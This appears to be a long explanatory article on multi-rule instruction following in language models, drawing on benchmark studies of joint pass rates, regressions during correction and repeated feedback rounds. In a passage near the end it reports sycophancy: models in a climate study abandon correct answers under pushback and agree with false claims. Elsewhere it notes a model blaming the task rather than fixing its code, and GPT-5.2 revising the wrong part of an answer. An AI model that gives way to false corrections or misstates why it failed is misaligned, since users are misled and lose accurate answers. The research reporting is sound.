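Each added rule multiplied the average joint pass rate by about 0.61. As the last row shows, a model given three rules followed each one about as often as a model given only one, but it had three chances to break a rule.

The rules are much harder than the novelist's. One task is to write a poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 failed it because one sentence ended with "sea" and the following one opened with "Sea-light". The hardest rule requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models failed all 369 of their combined attempts, while the two Gemini models succeeded in 6 of 62. A two-syllable limit is much easier, so the percentages in the table don't carry over to names, and the decline from left to right is more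 relevant.

The study did not test the newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and the only OpenAI model among the 14 is the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, whose weights anyone can download. Newer models would probably start from a higher rate with one rule, but it is harder to guess whether they would lose less with each added rule. Most of the 14, strong and weak alike, kept about a third of their single-rule rate at three rules, but the two Gemini models kept about half.

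### Why successes cluster

Models in this study kept 37.5 per cent of individual rules on average. They kept three at once 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent (0.375³) if the rules had failed independently. Part of that gap comes from averaging strong and weak models together. But when Xu and colleagues compared each model with its own independent prediction, all 14 still did better, by an average of 3 percentage points with two rules and 6 with three.

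They attribute this to the tasks. Some requests make all their rules hard to keep, so failures cluster in the same outputs and leave others clean. Suppose, for example, that a model keeps each rule with probability 0.63 in half the tasks and 0.12 in the other half. Overall it keeps 37.5 per cent of rules. But it keeps two rules together in (0.63² + 0.12²)/2, or 20.6 per cent, of tasks, and three together in 12.6 per cent, with nearly all of these successes in the easier half. Those figures almost exactly match the measured averages, even though the model keeps or breaks each rule independently within a task.

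The real tasks do vary this much. Of the 1,168 tasks that the researchers examined one by one, 421 were solved by none of the 14 models and 46 by all of them.

Task selection may also contribute. A set of three rules was kept only if a strong model could solve it within eight tries, so sets whose rules interfere with each other were less likely to be included. The remaining sets are therefore easier to follow than three rules picked at random, and may be easier than a user's own list of demands.

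Clustering would mean that some naming requests are easy throughout. Eight neutral names for American children born in the 2020s may well be such a request, whereas eight for characters in medieval Poland would make every rule hard to follow at once. The 66 per cent calculated above would then be too pessimistic as an average over many novelists, and of little use to a novelist writing about medieval Poland.

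### Format rules and rules about meaning

A second set of 1,471 tasks in the same benchmark uses mostly rules about meaning, such as staying in character as a tour guide. Models met 90.6 per cent of the individual rules in this set, compared with 37.5 per cent of the format rules. The tasks average 6.8 rules each, so even occasional failures on single rules lower the joint pass rate, which averaged 64.5 per cent. It fell from 75.7 per cent for tasks with one to three rules to 28.3 per cent for those with 15 to 20.

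The two sets were checked differently, so comparing them can't by itself show that models understand meaning better than form. Programs checked the format rules, while language models judged most of the rules about meaning, and a lenient judge makes any model appear to follow the rules better. Changing the judge moved a model's joint pass rate by about 7 points on average. The judges agreed only moderately on individual rules after correcting for chance (kappa between 0.53 and 0.64), though they ranked the models almost identically. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on this set, but the set consists of tasks it had already solved, and it was also one of the three judges.

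In the naming task, neutrality can be either kind of rule. When the novelist judges it by ear, it is a rule about meaning, and a name only has to sound right. The birth-record test makes it more like a format rule, since a name passes at 70 per cent and fails at 70.8. A model's first list will probably look worse under the birth-record test, although the names are the same.

Surge AI, a data company, reports that top models score under 40 per cent on its own benchmark, in which many rules depend on each other, as in a restaurant's staff schedule. The rule about first letters is a little like this, because each name limits which others can be used.

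### Whether reasoning helps

Models scored much higher on the format rules when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5 27B rose from 22.3 to 37.6 per cent and the smaller Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0 to 28.0. GPT-OSS 120B, which can't switch reasoning off, rose from 12.7 per cent at its lowest setting to 23.1 at its highest. Without reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored only about 7 points higher than the 4-billion one. Reasoning lengthened the Qwen models' responses from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000, and they still failed most tasks.

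Some of the apparent gap between the proprietary and open-weight models in the main comparison comes from their reasoning settings. Xu and colleagues ran the proprietary models with reasoning on and nearly all the open-weight ones with it off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6's overall 31.5 per cent.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) found cases in which reasoning made models worse at following instructions, and examined whether it drew their attention away from the rules. Senthil Kumar's *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval, an older set of 541 prompts with simple checkable rules. Switching reasoning on lowered the models' scores by between 0.6 and 3.5 points, but 10 to 20 per cent of prompts changed result, with somewhat more going from pass to fail than from fail to pass.

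Compliance with rules about counting or overall structure improved by about 5 points, while compliance with rules about exact local form, which one stray word or comma can break, fell by 8.5. Much of that drop came from changes in the length of the final answers. Among pairs of answers of similar length, it shrank to about 2 points. The researchers grouped the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the same split then appeared in all four models of another family, Hunyuan. Three of those four improved overall.

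The larger gains on the newer benchmark are compatible with this, since its rules are harder and its Qwen models are more recent. For the novelist's list, reasoning should help most with the first letters, which require planning across all eight names. It may help less with the choice of names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared four model families with and without reasoning and found that reasoning did not make names more varied, and if anything made them slightly less varied. A model that reasons may produce a list that passes every test but still contains the names the novelist has seen too often.

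### Whether the model loses track of the rules

Models don't seem to lose track of rules within the conversation lengths that Xu and colleagues tested. They kept rules about as well in conversations of ten user messages as in conversations of four, and kept a rule from the opening message about as often as one stated just before the final answer. The design can't fully separate the effect of a rule's age from that of conversation length, because the first rule always appears in the first message and is therefore as old as the conversation. Compliance with rules introduced later didn't consistently decline with age either.

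Accuracy does fall in 50-turn conversations, but the naming exchange has only four requests, and all its rules are in the first. If these results carry over to names, repeating the rules in capital letters would do little to improve the model's first draft, because the rules are already in its context and the difficulty is finding a set of eight names that meets them all at once.

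## Why fixing one rule breaks another

Only one of the eight names in the novelist's first list, Riley, needed replacing, yet each of the three revisions broke a rule that the previous list had met.

Correcting one rule violation can cause another in at least three ways. The model may rewrite parts of the answer that were right. It may give less weight to rules the correction doesn't mention. The rules may also be *coupled*, so that a change that satisfies one affects whether the answer satisfies another. The evidence is good for rewriting, suggestive for coupling and thin for giving less weight to unmentioned rules.

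### The causes in the naming exchange

In the first revision, the model only had to replace Riley, but it also replaced Hayden with Skyler, which produced the second S. It made the same mistake in the third revision. The novelist had complained about Hazel, which the model replaced with Marley, but it also replaced Rowan with Riley.

In the second revision, by contrast, the model replaced Skyler with Hazel to fix the two S's the novelist had complained about, and left the other seven names alone. This was the smallest possible change, so unnecessary rewriting can't explain why Hazel broke the neutrality rule. Coupling between the rules can explain it, because the new name had to avoid the letters R, Q, C, F, J, P and S, and a name that does, such as Hazel, may not be gender-neutral.

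Fixing neutrality can also break the letter rule. Once the novelist objects to Hazel, the obvious response is a more neutral name, but most would repeat an initial. Of the 14 short neutral names from a list on the blog nancy.cc, only Ari, Blake, Denver and Tatum start with a letter that none of the other seven names uses. The first correction was easier in this respect, since seven of the 14 could have replaced Riley.

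Each of the three corrections in the exchange named only one rule, and the model then broke another, as this explanation predicts. But no correction mentioned the other rules, so we can't tell whether leaving them out made a difference. A test would send the same faulty list back many times, sometimes with "Riley is banned" and sometimes with "Riley is banned, and the other rules still apply", and compare how often the model breaks a rule it had followed before.

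### The chance that one correction is enough

Suppose an answer has to meet *n* rules and breaks one of them, which the user points out. The model mends that rule with probability *f* and breaks each of the other *n* − 1 rules with probability *b*, all independently. The next draft then meets every rule with probability

P(all met) = *f*(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With five rules, *f* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, this is 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.52. The draft fixes the flagged rule but breaks at least one other with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 0.28. The flagged rule stays broken with probability 0.20. These values of *f* and *b* are invented, and the table shows how much the results depend on *b*.

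| *b* | Every rule met | Flagged rule mended, another broken | Flagged rule still broken | Average number of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 1.40 |

The last column is (1 − *f*) + (*n* − 1)*b*. Exactly one rule was broken before the correction, so in the bottom row the correction makes the answer worse on average, even though the model fixes that rule four times out of five. The break-even point is *b* = *f*/(*n* − 1), which is 0.2 for five rules and just under 0.09 for ten. When *b* is 0.1, a correction therefore improves the answer on average if there are five rules but makes it slightly worse if there are ten.

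Reducing how often the model breaks other rules can also help more than making it fix the flagged one more reliably. If the model fixed the flagged rule every time but still broke others at a rate (*b*) of 0.1, the chance of a clean draft would rise from 0.52 to 0.66. Cutting *b* to 0.02 without changing *f*, the rate at which it fixes the flagged rule, would raise that chance to 0.74.

The formula gives every rule the same *b*, although some rules break much more easily than others. The two-syllable limit, for example, never broke in the naming exchange. The formula also keeps *b* fixed, although a larger revision has more chances to break a rule. It covers only a single round in which the correction is right and a valid answer exists.

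The calculation also ignores coupling, because it assumes that fixing one rule has no effect on whether another breaks. Suppose half of the replacements that would fix the flagged rule repeat an initial, which breaks another rule. The chance of a clean draft then falls from 0.52 to 0.8 × 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.29. Dependence between rules can also raise the chance of a clean draft, if the breakages cluster in a few drafts and leave the rest clean.

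### What models do with feedback

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models up to five attempts at each task, with feedback after each failure, and stopped at the first success. The tasks came from seven sets, ranging from coding to medical questions. The feedback was a bare notice of failure, the checker's detailed results, or a critique written by a language model. For comparison, the models also made five independent attempts without feedback.

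AdvancedIF, where an answer has to follow several written instructions, is the benchmark closest to the novelist's task. On 30 of its tasks, the seven models passed between 40 and 67 per cent at the first attempt. When they were told after every failure whether they had met each requirement, they passed between 93 and 100 per cent within five attempts. Without feedback, they passed between 50 and 83 per cent within five attempts. So on tasks of this difficulty, regressions add rounds but rarely stop a capable model from eventually meeting all the requirements.

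On a harder set of tasks that test reasoning with specialist knowledge, feedback made more difference, but the results were worse. Models passed between 27 and 50 per cent of tasks within five attempts, compared with at most 13 per cent without feedback. The figures with feedback are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported whichever kind of detailed feedback had worked best for each model.

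Claude Opus 5.5 compared 842 revisions with the feedback that had prompted them and judged that 44 per cent addressed all of the feedback, 34 per cent some of it and 22 per cent none. A second Claude model independently labelled a sample of the revisions and agreed on 80 per cent of them. No human labelled any, and some of the models under test were also Claude models, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

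Revisions that addressed none of the feedback almost never passed, but many that addressed all of it also failed because they broke a requirement the earlier answer had met. Yen and colleagues saw this more often in AdvancedIF and the specialist set, where an answer must meet many criteria, than in coding.

Some models had the opposite problem and changed too little. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48 per cent of its coding revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Resubmitting the same code introduces no new errors, but it leaves the existing ones in place. In one run, Qwen3 Coder Flash wrote that a function's name didn't match the one in the tests, attributed the mismatch to a copying error in the task, and kept the old name, even though it had the information it needed to pass. Sonnet 4.6 passed the same task on its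 second attempt by renaming the function.

How much the models fixed depended heavily on the content of the feedback. In the specialist set, the researchers took the requirements that a first attempt had failed and measured how many the best later attempt met. The figure was 74 per cent with a critic that knew the grading criteria, 37 per cent with a critic that didn't, and 34 per cent when the models were told only that the attempt had failed. Models that started afresh each time, with no feedback, also managed 37 per cent, so feedback that missed the fault helped no more than another try. The novelist's corrections name the actual fault, which is one reason to look at *b* rather than *f* for what goes wrong in the naming exchange.

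A model that does well on its own doesn't necessarily use feedback well. Across 26 pairings of a model with a task set, the gain from more independent attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from feedback (−0.08). With so few pairings, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.31, but a strong link looks unlikely.

### How often a repair breaks something

In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) counted regressions check by check. Their tasks used Terraform, a language for describing the storage, networks and permissions a programmer wants from a cloud provider. A program called Checkov tested the code against a set of security rules. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote Terraform code for 458 requests under 15 set-ups. Whenever the code failed, the model received the errors and tried to repair it, up to five times. This produced 5,968 timelines,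 each containing the successive versions of the code for one request in one set-up.

At least one regression occurred in 13.8 per cent of the timelines by a loose count and 3.3 per cent by a strict count. The two differ because one check can apply to several parts of the same code. Suppose the code sets up two encrypted storage buckets, and a repair leaves one of them unencrypted. The loose count records a regression because the encryption check now fails somewhere. The strict count doesn't, because it requires a check that had passed everywhere to fail everywhere.

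The strict count therefore misses real damage. But the loose count, as Agyekum and Santos define it, can also record damage where there was none. Suppose one bucket is encrypted and the other isn't, and the repair changes neither. The encryption check passes for one bucket before the repair and fails for the other after it, so the loose count includes a regression that didn't happen. The true rate lies between the two counts. The researchers defend 3.3 per cent as the cautious estimate but recommend that people running such systems act on the loose count.

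The novelist's standard is closer to the loose one, because Hazel makes the list break the neutrality rule even though the other seven names are still neutral. In the naming exchange, the strict count would include the repeated S, because the letter rule applies to the whole list, but not Hazel or the return of Riley.

The percentages of timelines also understate the risk in any one repair, because some timelines had no repair or had one that the researchers couldn't compare. Of the 4,440 repairs with Checkov results from before and after, 24.8 per cent contained a regression by the loose count and 5.2 per cent by the strict one. These figures come from models available in December 2024, and each set-up ran only once. Newer models may well preserve more, as Agyekum and Santos acknowledge.

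Of the checks that regressed by the loose count, 36.6 per cent passed again later in the same timeline, usually at the next repair. The researchers report that 28.5 per cent of timelines contained a check that oscillated, meaning it passed, failed and passed again, or failed, passed and failed again. Both sequences include a change from pass to fail, so these timelines should also count as regressing, but the researchers counted only 13.8 per cent of timelines that way. They must have counted oscillation more loosely than regression, and 28.5 per cent is probably too high.

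People also break one thing while fixing another. Agyekum and Santos cite an earlier study of 78 security flaws at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Programmers had introduced these flaws while fixing other bugs.

### Why best-so-far scores hide regressions

Earlier work on this kind of repair mostly reported the best score reached so far, which can never fall, even when a revision makes the list worse. If three successive lists meet three, four and then two of the novelist's rules, their best-so-far scores are three, four and four.

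In the Terraform study, the highest share of checks passed so far rose from 73 to 83 per cent over the five repairs. The share passed by each new version peaked at 83.4 per cent after the fourth repair and fell to 82.6 after the fifth. The check-by-check counts are better evidence of regressions than this small drop, which may be partly due to a change in the group measured. Timelines ended once the code passed every check, so the 1,029 with results after the fifth repair were a harder group than the 1,393 with results after the fourth.

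A score can rise even when a revision breaks something that worked. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that passes two of five test cases. A revision repairs two more cases but breaks one that had passed, so the total rises from two to three and looks like simple progress.

Yen and colleagues' figures for regression in the specialist set have a similar limitation. The best later attempt broke about 2 per cent of the requirements that the first attempt had met. This rate can't be read as the chance that a revision breaks a rule, because picking the best attempt leaves out most of the bad revisions, and the rate was about the same when models tried again without seeing their earlier answer.

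Best-so-far scores are still useful for someone who keeps every version and can tell which is best. The novelist in the naming exchange could have gone back to an earlier list, but that wouldn't have helped, because each of the four lists meets exactly three rules.

### Size of the revision

If rewriting causes regressions, larger revisions should cause more of them. In the Terraform study, repairs with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for repairs without one. Agyekum and Santos attributed 79 per cent of the regressions to restructuring, in which the model adds, removes or renames whole blocks of code while fixing an error and loses security settings as a result.

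The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. A program assigned the causes from the code changes, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It tested for restructuring first, so a repair that both restructured the code and deleted a security setting counted as restructuring. More importantly, it sorted only the repairs that contained a regression. If most harmless repairs also restructured the code, restructuring would not explain much about why regressions happen.

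The link with the number of lines changed doesn't have that problem, but it is only a correlation, and hard requests may lead both to long repairs and to regressions. The result also depends on how regressions are counted. When both models could look up relevant security documents, Mistral Large typically changed 32 lines per repair and Gemini 2.0 Flash 8. By the loose count, Mistral regressed in 33 to 41 per cent of timelines and Gemini in 2 to 5 per cent, but by the strict count neither model regressed at all. Mistral's code contained more separate parts for each check to apply to, so some of the gap comes from the loose count itself rather than from the longer repairs.

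Cao and colleagues come closer to showing cause and effect, because they changed how much the model could rewrite. They had language models write solvers, which are programs for problems such as planning delivery routes, and revise them after seeing the results on a few test cases. Solvers that had worked often stopped working, sometimes repeatedly, which they call "feasibility oscillation". In two example runs with existing methods, a solver passed all five cases and then passed none after the next revision. Both revisions were large, measuring 0.56 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 (identical code) to 1 (nothing in common).

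The researchers then added an instruction that narrowed the permitted changes as more cases passed. When few cases passed, the model could replace the whole algorithm. When most passed, it could adjust numerical settings and make small, targeted changes to the solver's decision rules. When all passed, it had to leave the solver unchanged unless changing a setting had a clear benefit. The model received the same feedback as before. Across nine problems and four language models, the share of runs that converged rose from 55.2 to 91.4 per cent, and the survival rate, which measures how well working solvers keep working, rose from 40.0 to 92.3 per cent.

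Survival rose partly because the model was instructed to change almost nothing once every case passed, and an unchanged program can't regress. This confirms that the earlier losses came from unnecessary rewriting, but the novelist's situation is different because there is always something left to fix. The rise in convergence is more relevant to the novelist, since it covers the stage at which some cases still fail. In one run on delivery routes, four of five cases passed, and the model fixed the fifth by adjusting three numerical settings without changing the solver's logic.

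Larger revisions sometimes work better, though. In another run, only one case in five passed until the model replaced the core algorithm, after which all five did. When Cao and colleagues kept the permitted scope fixed, allowing broad changes scored higher than allowing only conservative ones (69.1 against 65.4 per cent on an index that combines how many solutions are valid with how good they are). Adjusting the scope to the number of passing cases scored 72.8. For the novelist, this suggests replacing just the one name if only one is bad, and perhaps starting the list again if six are.

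A model can also revise its response without fixing the error. In one of Yen and colleagues' examples, the instructions told the assistant to advise on side jobs and decline other questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting pointless, and GPT-5.2 answered. The feedback pointed out that it should have declined, but in each revision GPT-5.2 kept its answer and changed the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. Nobody had objected to those recommendations, and all five attempts failed the same requirement.

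Models may preserve what is already right by copying it from the previous version in their context. If so, they should do worse when that version is missing. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 percentage points on a set of health questions and by 6.1 on the specialist set, but hardly changed in coding or on AdvancedIF. The declines are only weak support for the copying explanation, because the summary may also have lost details other than the earlier wording. The AdvancedIF result counts against the explanation for tasks like the novelist's.

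### Rules that the correction doesn't mention

No study seems to have directly tested whether a complaint about one rule leads a model to neglect the others, though it would make sense, since people in a hurry often do the same. Agyekum and Santos point out that the feedback in repair loops like theirs lists the checks that the model's last version failed but not the ones it passed. They suggest adding a warning whenever a previously passing check fails, but they did not try it.

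The model still has the other rules in its context, so if leaving them out of a correction leads the model to break them, it must be because the correction makes one rule stand out.

Some evidence suggests that mentioning every rule in the feedback is not enough to stop models from breaking rules they had followed. On AdvancedIF, the detailed feedback gave a verdict on each requirement, including those the answer had met, but breaking previously met requirements was still a marked problem. However, telling a model that it met a requirement differs from telling it to keep meeting it, and the researchers didn't compare this feedback with feedback that listed only the failures.

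The solver experiments support the same conclusion. Cao and colleagues tried giving the model feedback with a few representative failures and every case that already passed, without limiting how much it could rewrite. The survival rate rose only from 40.0 to 46.6 per cent, far less than when they limited the scope of the revision. Another version also marked which failures were new since the last revision. With the scope held fixed, it improved the overall score by 6.5 per cent over full feedback, compared with 5.1 and 5.2 per cent for two versions without those marks. The small extra gain might come from marking the new failures, but the versions also differed in other ways.

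Reminding the model of the other rules quite possibly helps a little in a chat. This is a reasonable guess, but there is currently less evidence for it than for the advice to change fewer things.

### Coupled rules

Yen and colleagues describe a run that closely resembles the naming exchange. GPT-5.2 had to review the materials for a podcast under 18 requirements. After each attempt, it received questions about the faults from a second instance of itself that knew the requirements. It met the 14 requirements not shown in this table on every attempt.

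| Requirement | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag damaging generalisations about groups | broken | holds | broken | broken | holds |
| Flag discriminatory interview questions | broken | broken | holds | holds | holds |
| Don't fix content that raises serious ethical concerns | broken | broken | holds | holds | broken |
| Use the three set status labels | broken | broken | broken | holds | holds |

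The number of broken requirements falls from four to one, but the run never passes because the remaining broken requirement keeps changing. The final step shows how requirements can be coupled. A reviewer who flags a damaging generalisation will naturally suggest better wording, but another requirement forbids fixing serious problems. In its fifth attempt, GPT-5.2 flagged the generalisation but proposed rewrites instead of passing the matter on to someone else, which broke a requirement it had met twice. Feedback in an earlier round had already covered this point.

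GPT-5.2 had met 14, 15, 16 and 17 requirements before its four revisions, so it had 62 chances to break one. It broke two, or about 3 per cent. That rate is low compared with the invented figures above, but with 17 requirements to preserve, a model that breaks 3.2 per cent of them will still break at least one in about 43 per cent of its revisions.

The other models all passed this task, though two of them first broke new requirements while fixing old ones. Claude Opus 4.7 broke two requirements, then a different one, then another, and then passed. Qwen3.6 Max broke one requirement, then three others, and passed on its third attempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed on its first attempt. Yen and colleagues picked this example because they had noticed it, so it shows what can happen but not how often. The grader, itself a language model, graded the status labels more leniently in later attempts, which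 may explain one of the apparent repairs.

There are also hints of coupling in the Terraform study. Three checks on access permissions accounted for a third of the regressions in the loose count and were the most prone to oscillate. Agyekum and Santos suggest that the models cycled between versions that each satisfied some of the permission rules but not the rest. However, access rules accounted for 38.5 per cent of the regressions in the loose count and only 9.2 per cent in the strict one, so much of this pattern may come from how the loose count handles several parts at once. Cao and colleagues also describe the constraints on their solvers as tightly coupled, but they did not test whether loosely coupled ones regress less.

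Coupling is easier to demonstrate for names than to measure in code. Ten of the 14 neutral names would repeat an initial if they took Hazel's place, whichever model writes the list. Editing only the faulty name would have prevented the regressions involving Skyler and Riley, but the one involving Hazel occurred even though the model edited only the faulty name. A model can avoid this problem by checking each candidate against every rule before choosing it, as long as a suitable name exists.

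### Mistaken corrections

Users sometimes correct a model when it hasn't broken a rule. Suppose a list of names meets every requirement, but the novelist miscounts and complains that Finley has three syllables. The model should say that it has two and keep the list. If it apologises and replaces Finley, it loses a good name and risks breaking another rule.

In *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London tested how readily models give up correct answers. According to allAfrica (2026), the researchers challenged climate answers that 15 models had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by offering made-up evidence. Every model gave up some correct answers, and some models agreed with falsehoods, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate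 change. The researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenge. If both figures describe the same test answers, disagreement alone overturned roughly a quarter of all the models' answers.

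The results may not describe every current assistant. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report doesn't break down this experiment's results by model. Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with 27 conversations about three false claims, and none of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini called the claim false in every reply. The free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. This was one person's informal test, but it suggests that models differ considerably and need not give way at once.

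Climate facts also differ from the rules for a list of names because the user has no say over what drives the climate, whereas the novelist can decide some of the naming rules. If neutrality depends on the novelist's ear, and Quinn sounds to the novelist like a boy's name, the model is right to replace it. If the test is birth records, the novelist can be wrong about Quinn, just as anyone can be wrong about the number of syllables in Finley. A model should therefore defer to the user on matters of taste but not of fact, which requires it to distinguish between the two kinds of rule. The climate experiment covers only the factual kind.

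A model that holds firm when the correction is right persists in its mistake, as GPT-5.2 did when it went on answering the question about painting. Mistaken corrections don't come only from people. Yen and colleagues had a model label 1,035 revisions, and it judged that 131 of them followed feedback containing no valid request. This can happen, for example, when a test contradicts the task.

The mend-and-break formula gives a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose a list meets all five of a user's rules, but the user mistakenly complains and the model revises it. If the revision breaks each rule with probability 0.1, the new list has only a 59 per cent chance of meeting all five (0.9⁵). The user thought the old list was faulty, so they have no reason to go back to it.

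## What further rounds of correction achieve

The novelist's third revision brought Riley back, so the obvious next step is a fourth correction. Further corrections help on average. When researchers keep returning failed tasks with feedback, the share of tasks with a fully correct answer keeps rising for many rounds. But most of the gain comes from the first two or three corrections, and many tasks hardly benefit.

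### Twenty attempts at the same task

*Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest series of this kind. Its benchmark, Meeseeks, has over 700 tasks with requirements that a checker can test objectively. In one example, the model must write 32 informal and 40 formal comments on a video about financial services, each exactly seven words long. After a failed attempt, the model receives a list of the requirements it missed, followed by the whole original question. Each correction therefore restates every rule, whereas the novelist only writes "Riley is banned".

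The first version of the study, from spring 2025, gave models three attempts. Over those attempts, the share of fully correct answers rose from 58.3 to 73.4 to 78.1 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, and from 31.2 to 45.3 to 53.1 per cent for GPT-4o. A later version gave 17 models 20 attempts each.

| Tasks solved so far | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 5 | Attempts 16–20 (average) |
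|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking | 43.8% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 77.9% | 89.9% |
| o3-mini (high) | 56.7% | 69.4% | 74.4% | 79.4% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.1% | 55.5% | 63.7% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.5% | 55.0% | 57.2% | 60.9% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 42.5% | 48.3% | 53.2% | 56.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 34.8% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 45.3% | 47.0% |
| Average of all 17 models | 41.1% | 53.8% | 59.8% | 65.7% | 73.5% |

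The researchers stop asking a model about a task once it has met every requirement, so these scores, like any best-so-far score, can't fall.

The gap between models widened with correction, although the researchers had expected it to narrow because the better models had fewer tasks left to gain. Scores ranged from 33 to 57 per cent on the first attempt and from 47 to 90 per cent on the last. Claude Sonnet 4 started 7 points behind Kimi K2 and finished 17 points ahead, so a model's first score is a poor guide to how well it responds to correction.

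All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The ACL conference version of *Meeseeks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks in Chinese and English and again reports that nearly all models fall short after 20 rounds.

### Why the gains shrink

On average, the first correction raised the share of tasks solved by about 13 percentage points, and the next three added 6, 4 and 2. Some of that decline is inevitable, because each round leaves fewer failed tasks to fix. But the share of the remaining failures that each correction fixed also fell, from 22 per cent to 13, then 9, then 6. If that share had stayed at 22 per cent, the models would have solved 78 per cent of the tasks by the fifth attempt and over 99 per cent by the twentieth.

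Differences between tasks could explain this. In an invented example, 41 per cent of tasks succeed at the first attempt, matching the measured average. Another 28 per cent have a 45 per cent chance of success at each correction, and the last 31 per cent never succeed. The first four corrections would add 13, 7, 4 and 2 percentage points, very close to the measured gains. The fixable tasks run out quickly, and the average levels off because the remaining tasks never succeed. The real scores rose a little further than this example allows, so the hard tasks did sometimes succeed.

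The figures don't prove that explanation. Averaging strong and weak models produces some of the same pattern. The gains would also shrink if each failed attempt made the next one less likely to succeed, for instance because the model copies from its rejected answers. Scores per round can't show whether the model keeps failing because the task is hard or because of its earlier failures in the conversation.

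### What the average hides about a single conversation

The rise from 41 to 73 per cent is across all tasks. No single conversation follows that curve, because each task is either solved or unsolved at every attempt. An answer that still fails may have moved closer to success, got worse, or fixed one rule and broken another, as in the naming exchange.

A user in the middle of a conversation needs to know the chance that the next correction will work after all the earlier ones have failed. Across the 17 models, the first correction succeeded about one time in five. After the fifth failure, each further correction succeeded roughly one time in fifty. At that stage, Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking had the highest success rate, about 6 per cent per round, and Qwen3 14B had the lowest, about 0.25 per cent.

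In the invented example, the user can't see whether a failed task is fixable, but each failure is evidence that it isn't. After the first answer fails, the chance that the task is fixable is 28/59, or 47 per cent. After three failed corrections, that chance falls to 13 per cent, and a fourth correction has about a 6 per cent chance of working.

These odds apply to the benchmark's mix of tasks. The novelist's odds depend on the rules and the model, and are zero if the rules can no longer all be satisfied at once.

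### Where correction stalls

Length is the clearest case. Suppose the rule allows 360 to 440 words and the first answer has 300. When the feedback gives that count, the model might go up to 330. Told that this is still too short, it may jump to 600, then drop to 100 after the next correction. The output changes a great deal each time, but the same rule stays broken. Wang and colleagues found that many models still hadn't fixed such errors after 20 rounds. Models did much better at short lengths, which suggests that a two-syllable limit would be easier to meet.

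The results for lists are more worrying for the novelist. When a task called for many titles or names, the models produced many duplicates and hardly improved even when the feedback identified them. Avoiding duplicates is like avoiding repeated initials, because whether an item is acceptable depends on the rest of the list. But the benchmark's lists can be much longer than eight names, so the novelist's list should be easier to repair.

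In other tasks, the model had misunderstood the request. When asked to edit a prompt enclosed in special symbols, most models carried out the enclosed prompt instead, and many still failed after feedback explaining what the user wanted. A few tasks required knowledge that the models lacked. Nearly all the models failed to write text that followed a classical Chinese tone pattern, even though the feedback gave the tones of what they had written. Only o3-mini used that information to satisfy the pattern.

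### The lead of reasoning models

The first version of the Meeseeks study concluded that reasoning models lose their advantage as corrections accumulate, and that models without reasoning sometimes overtake them by the third attempt. The later version concluded that most reasoning models gain more from feedback than models without reasoning do. It tested five models both with and without reasoning, which allows a direct comparison.

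| Lead with reasoning on, in percentage points | Attempt 1 | Attempt 3 | Attempts 16–20 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | −6.7 | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |

For the three strongest models, the lead narrowed over the first three attempts. It then widened again for two of them and stayed small only for Claude Opus 4. The earlier conclusion may therefore have come partly from stopping at the third attempt, although the two versions also tested different sets of models.

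The pattern may arise because a couple of corrections give a non-reasoning model some of the checking that a reasoning model does before it answers. The remaining faults are those that take deliberate counting to avoid. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models worked out lengths and proportions in advance, checked how often a required word appeared, and were less prone to the large swings in length.

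### Repairing code with one rule

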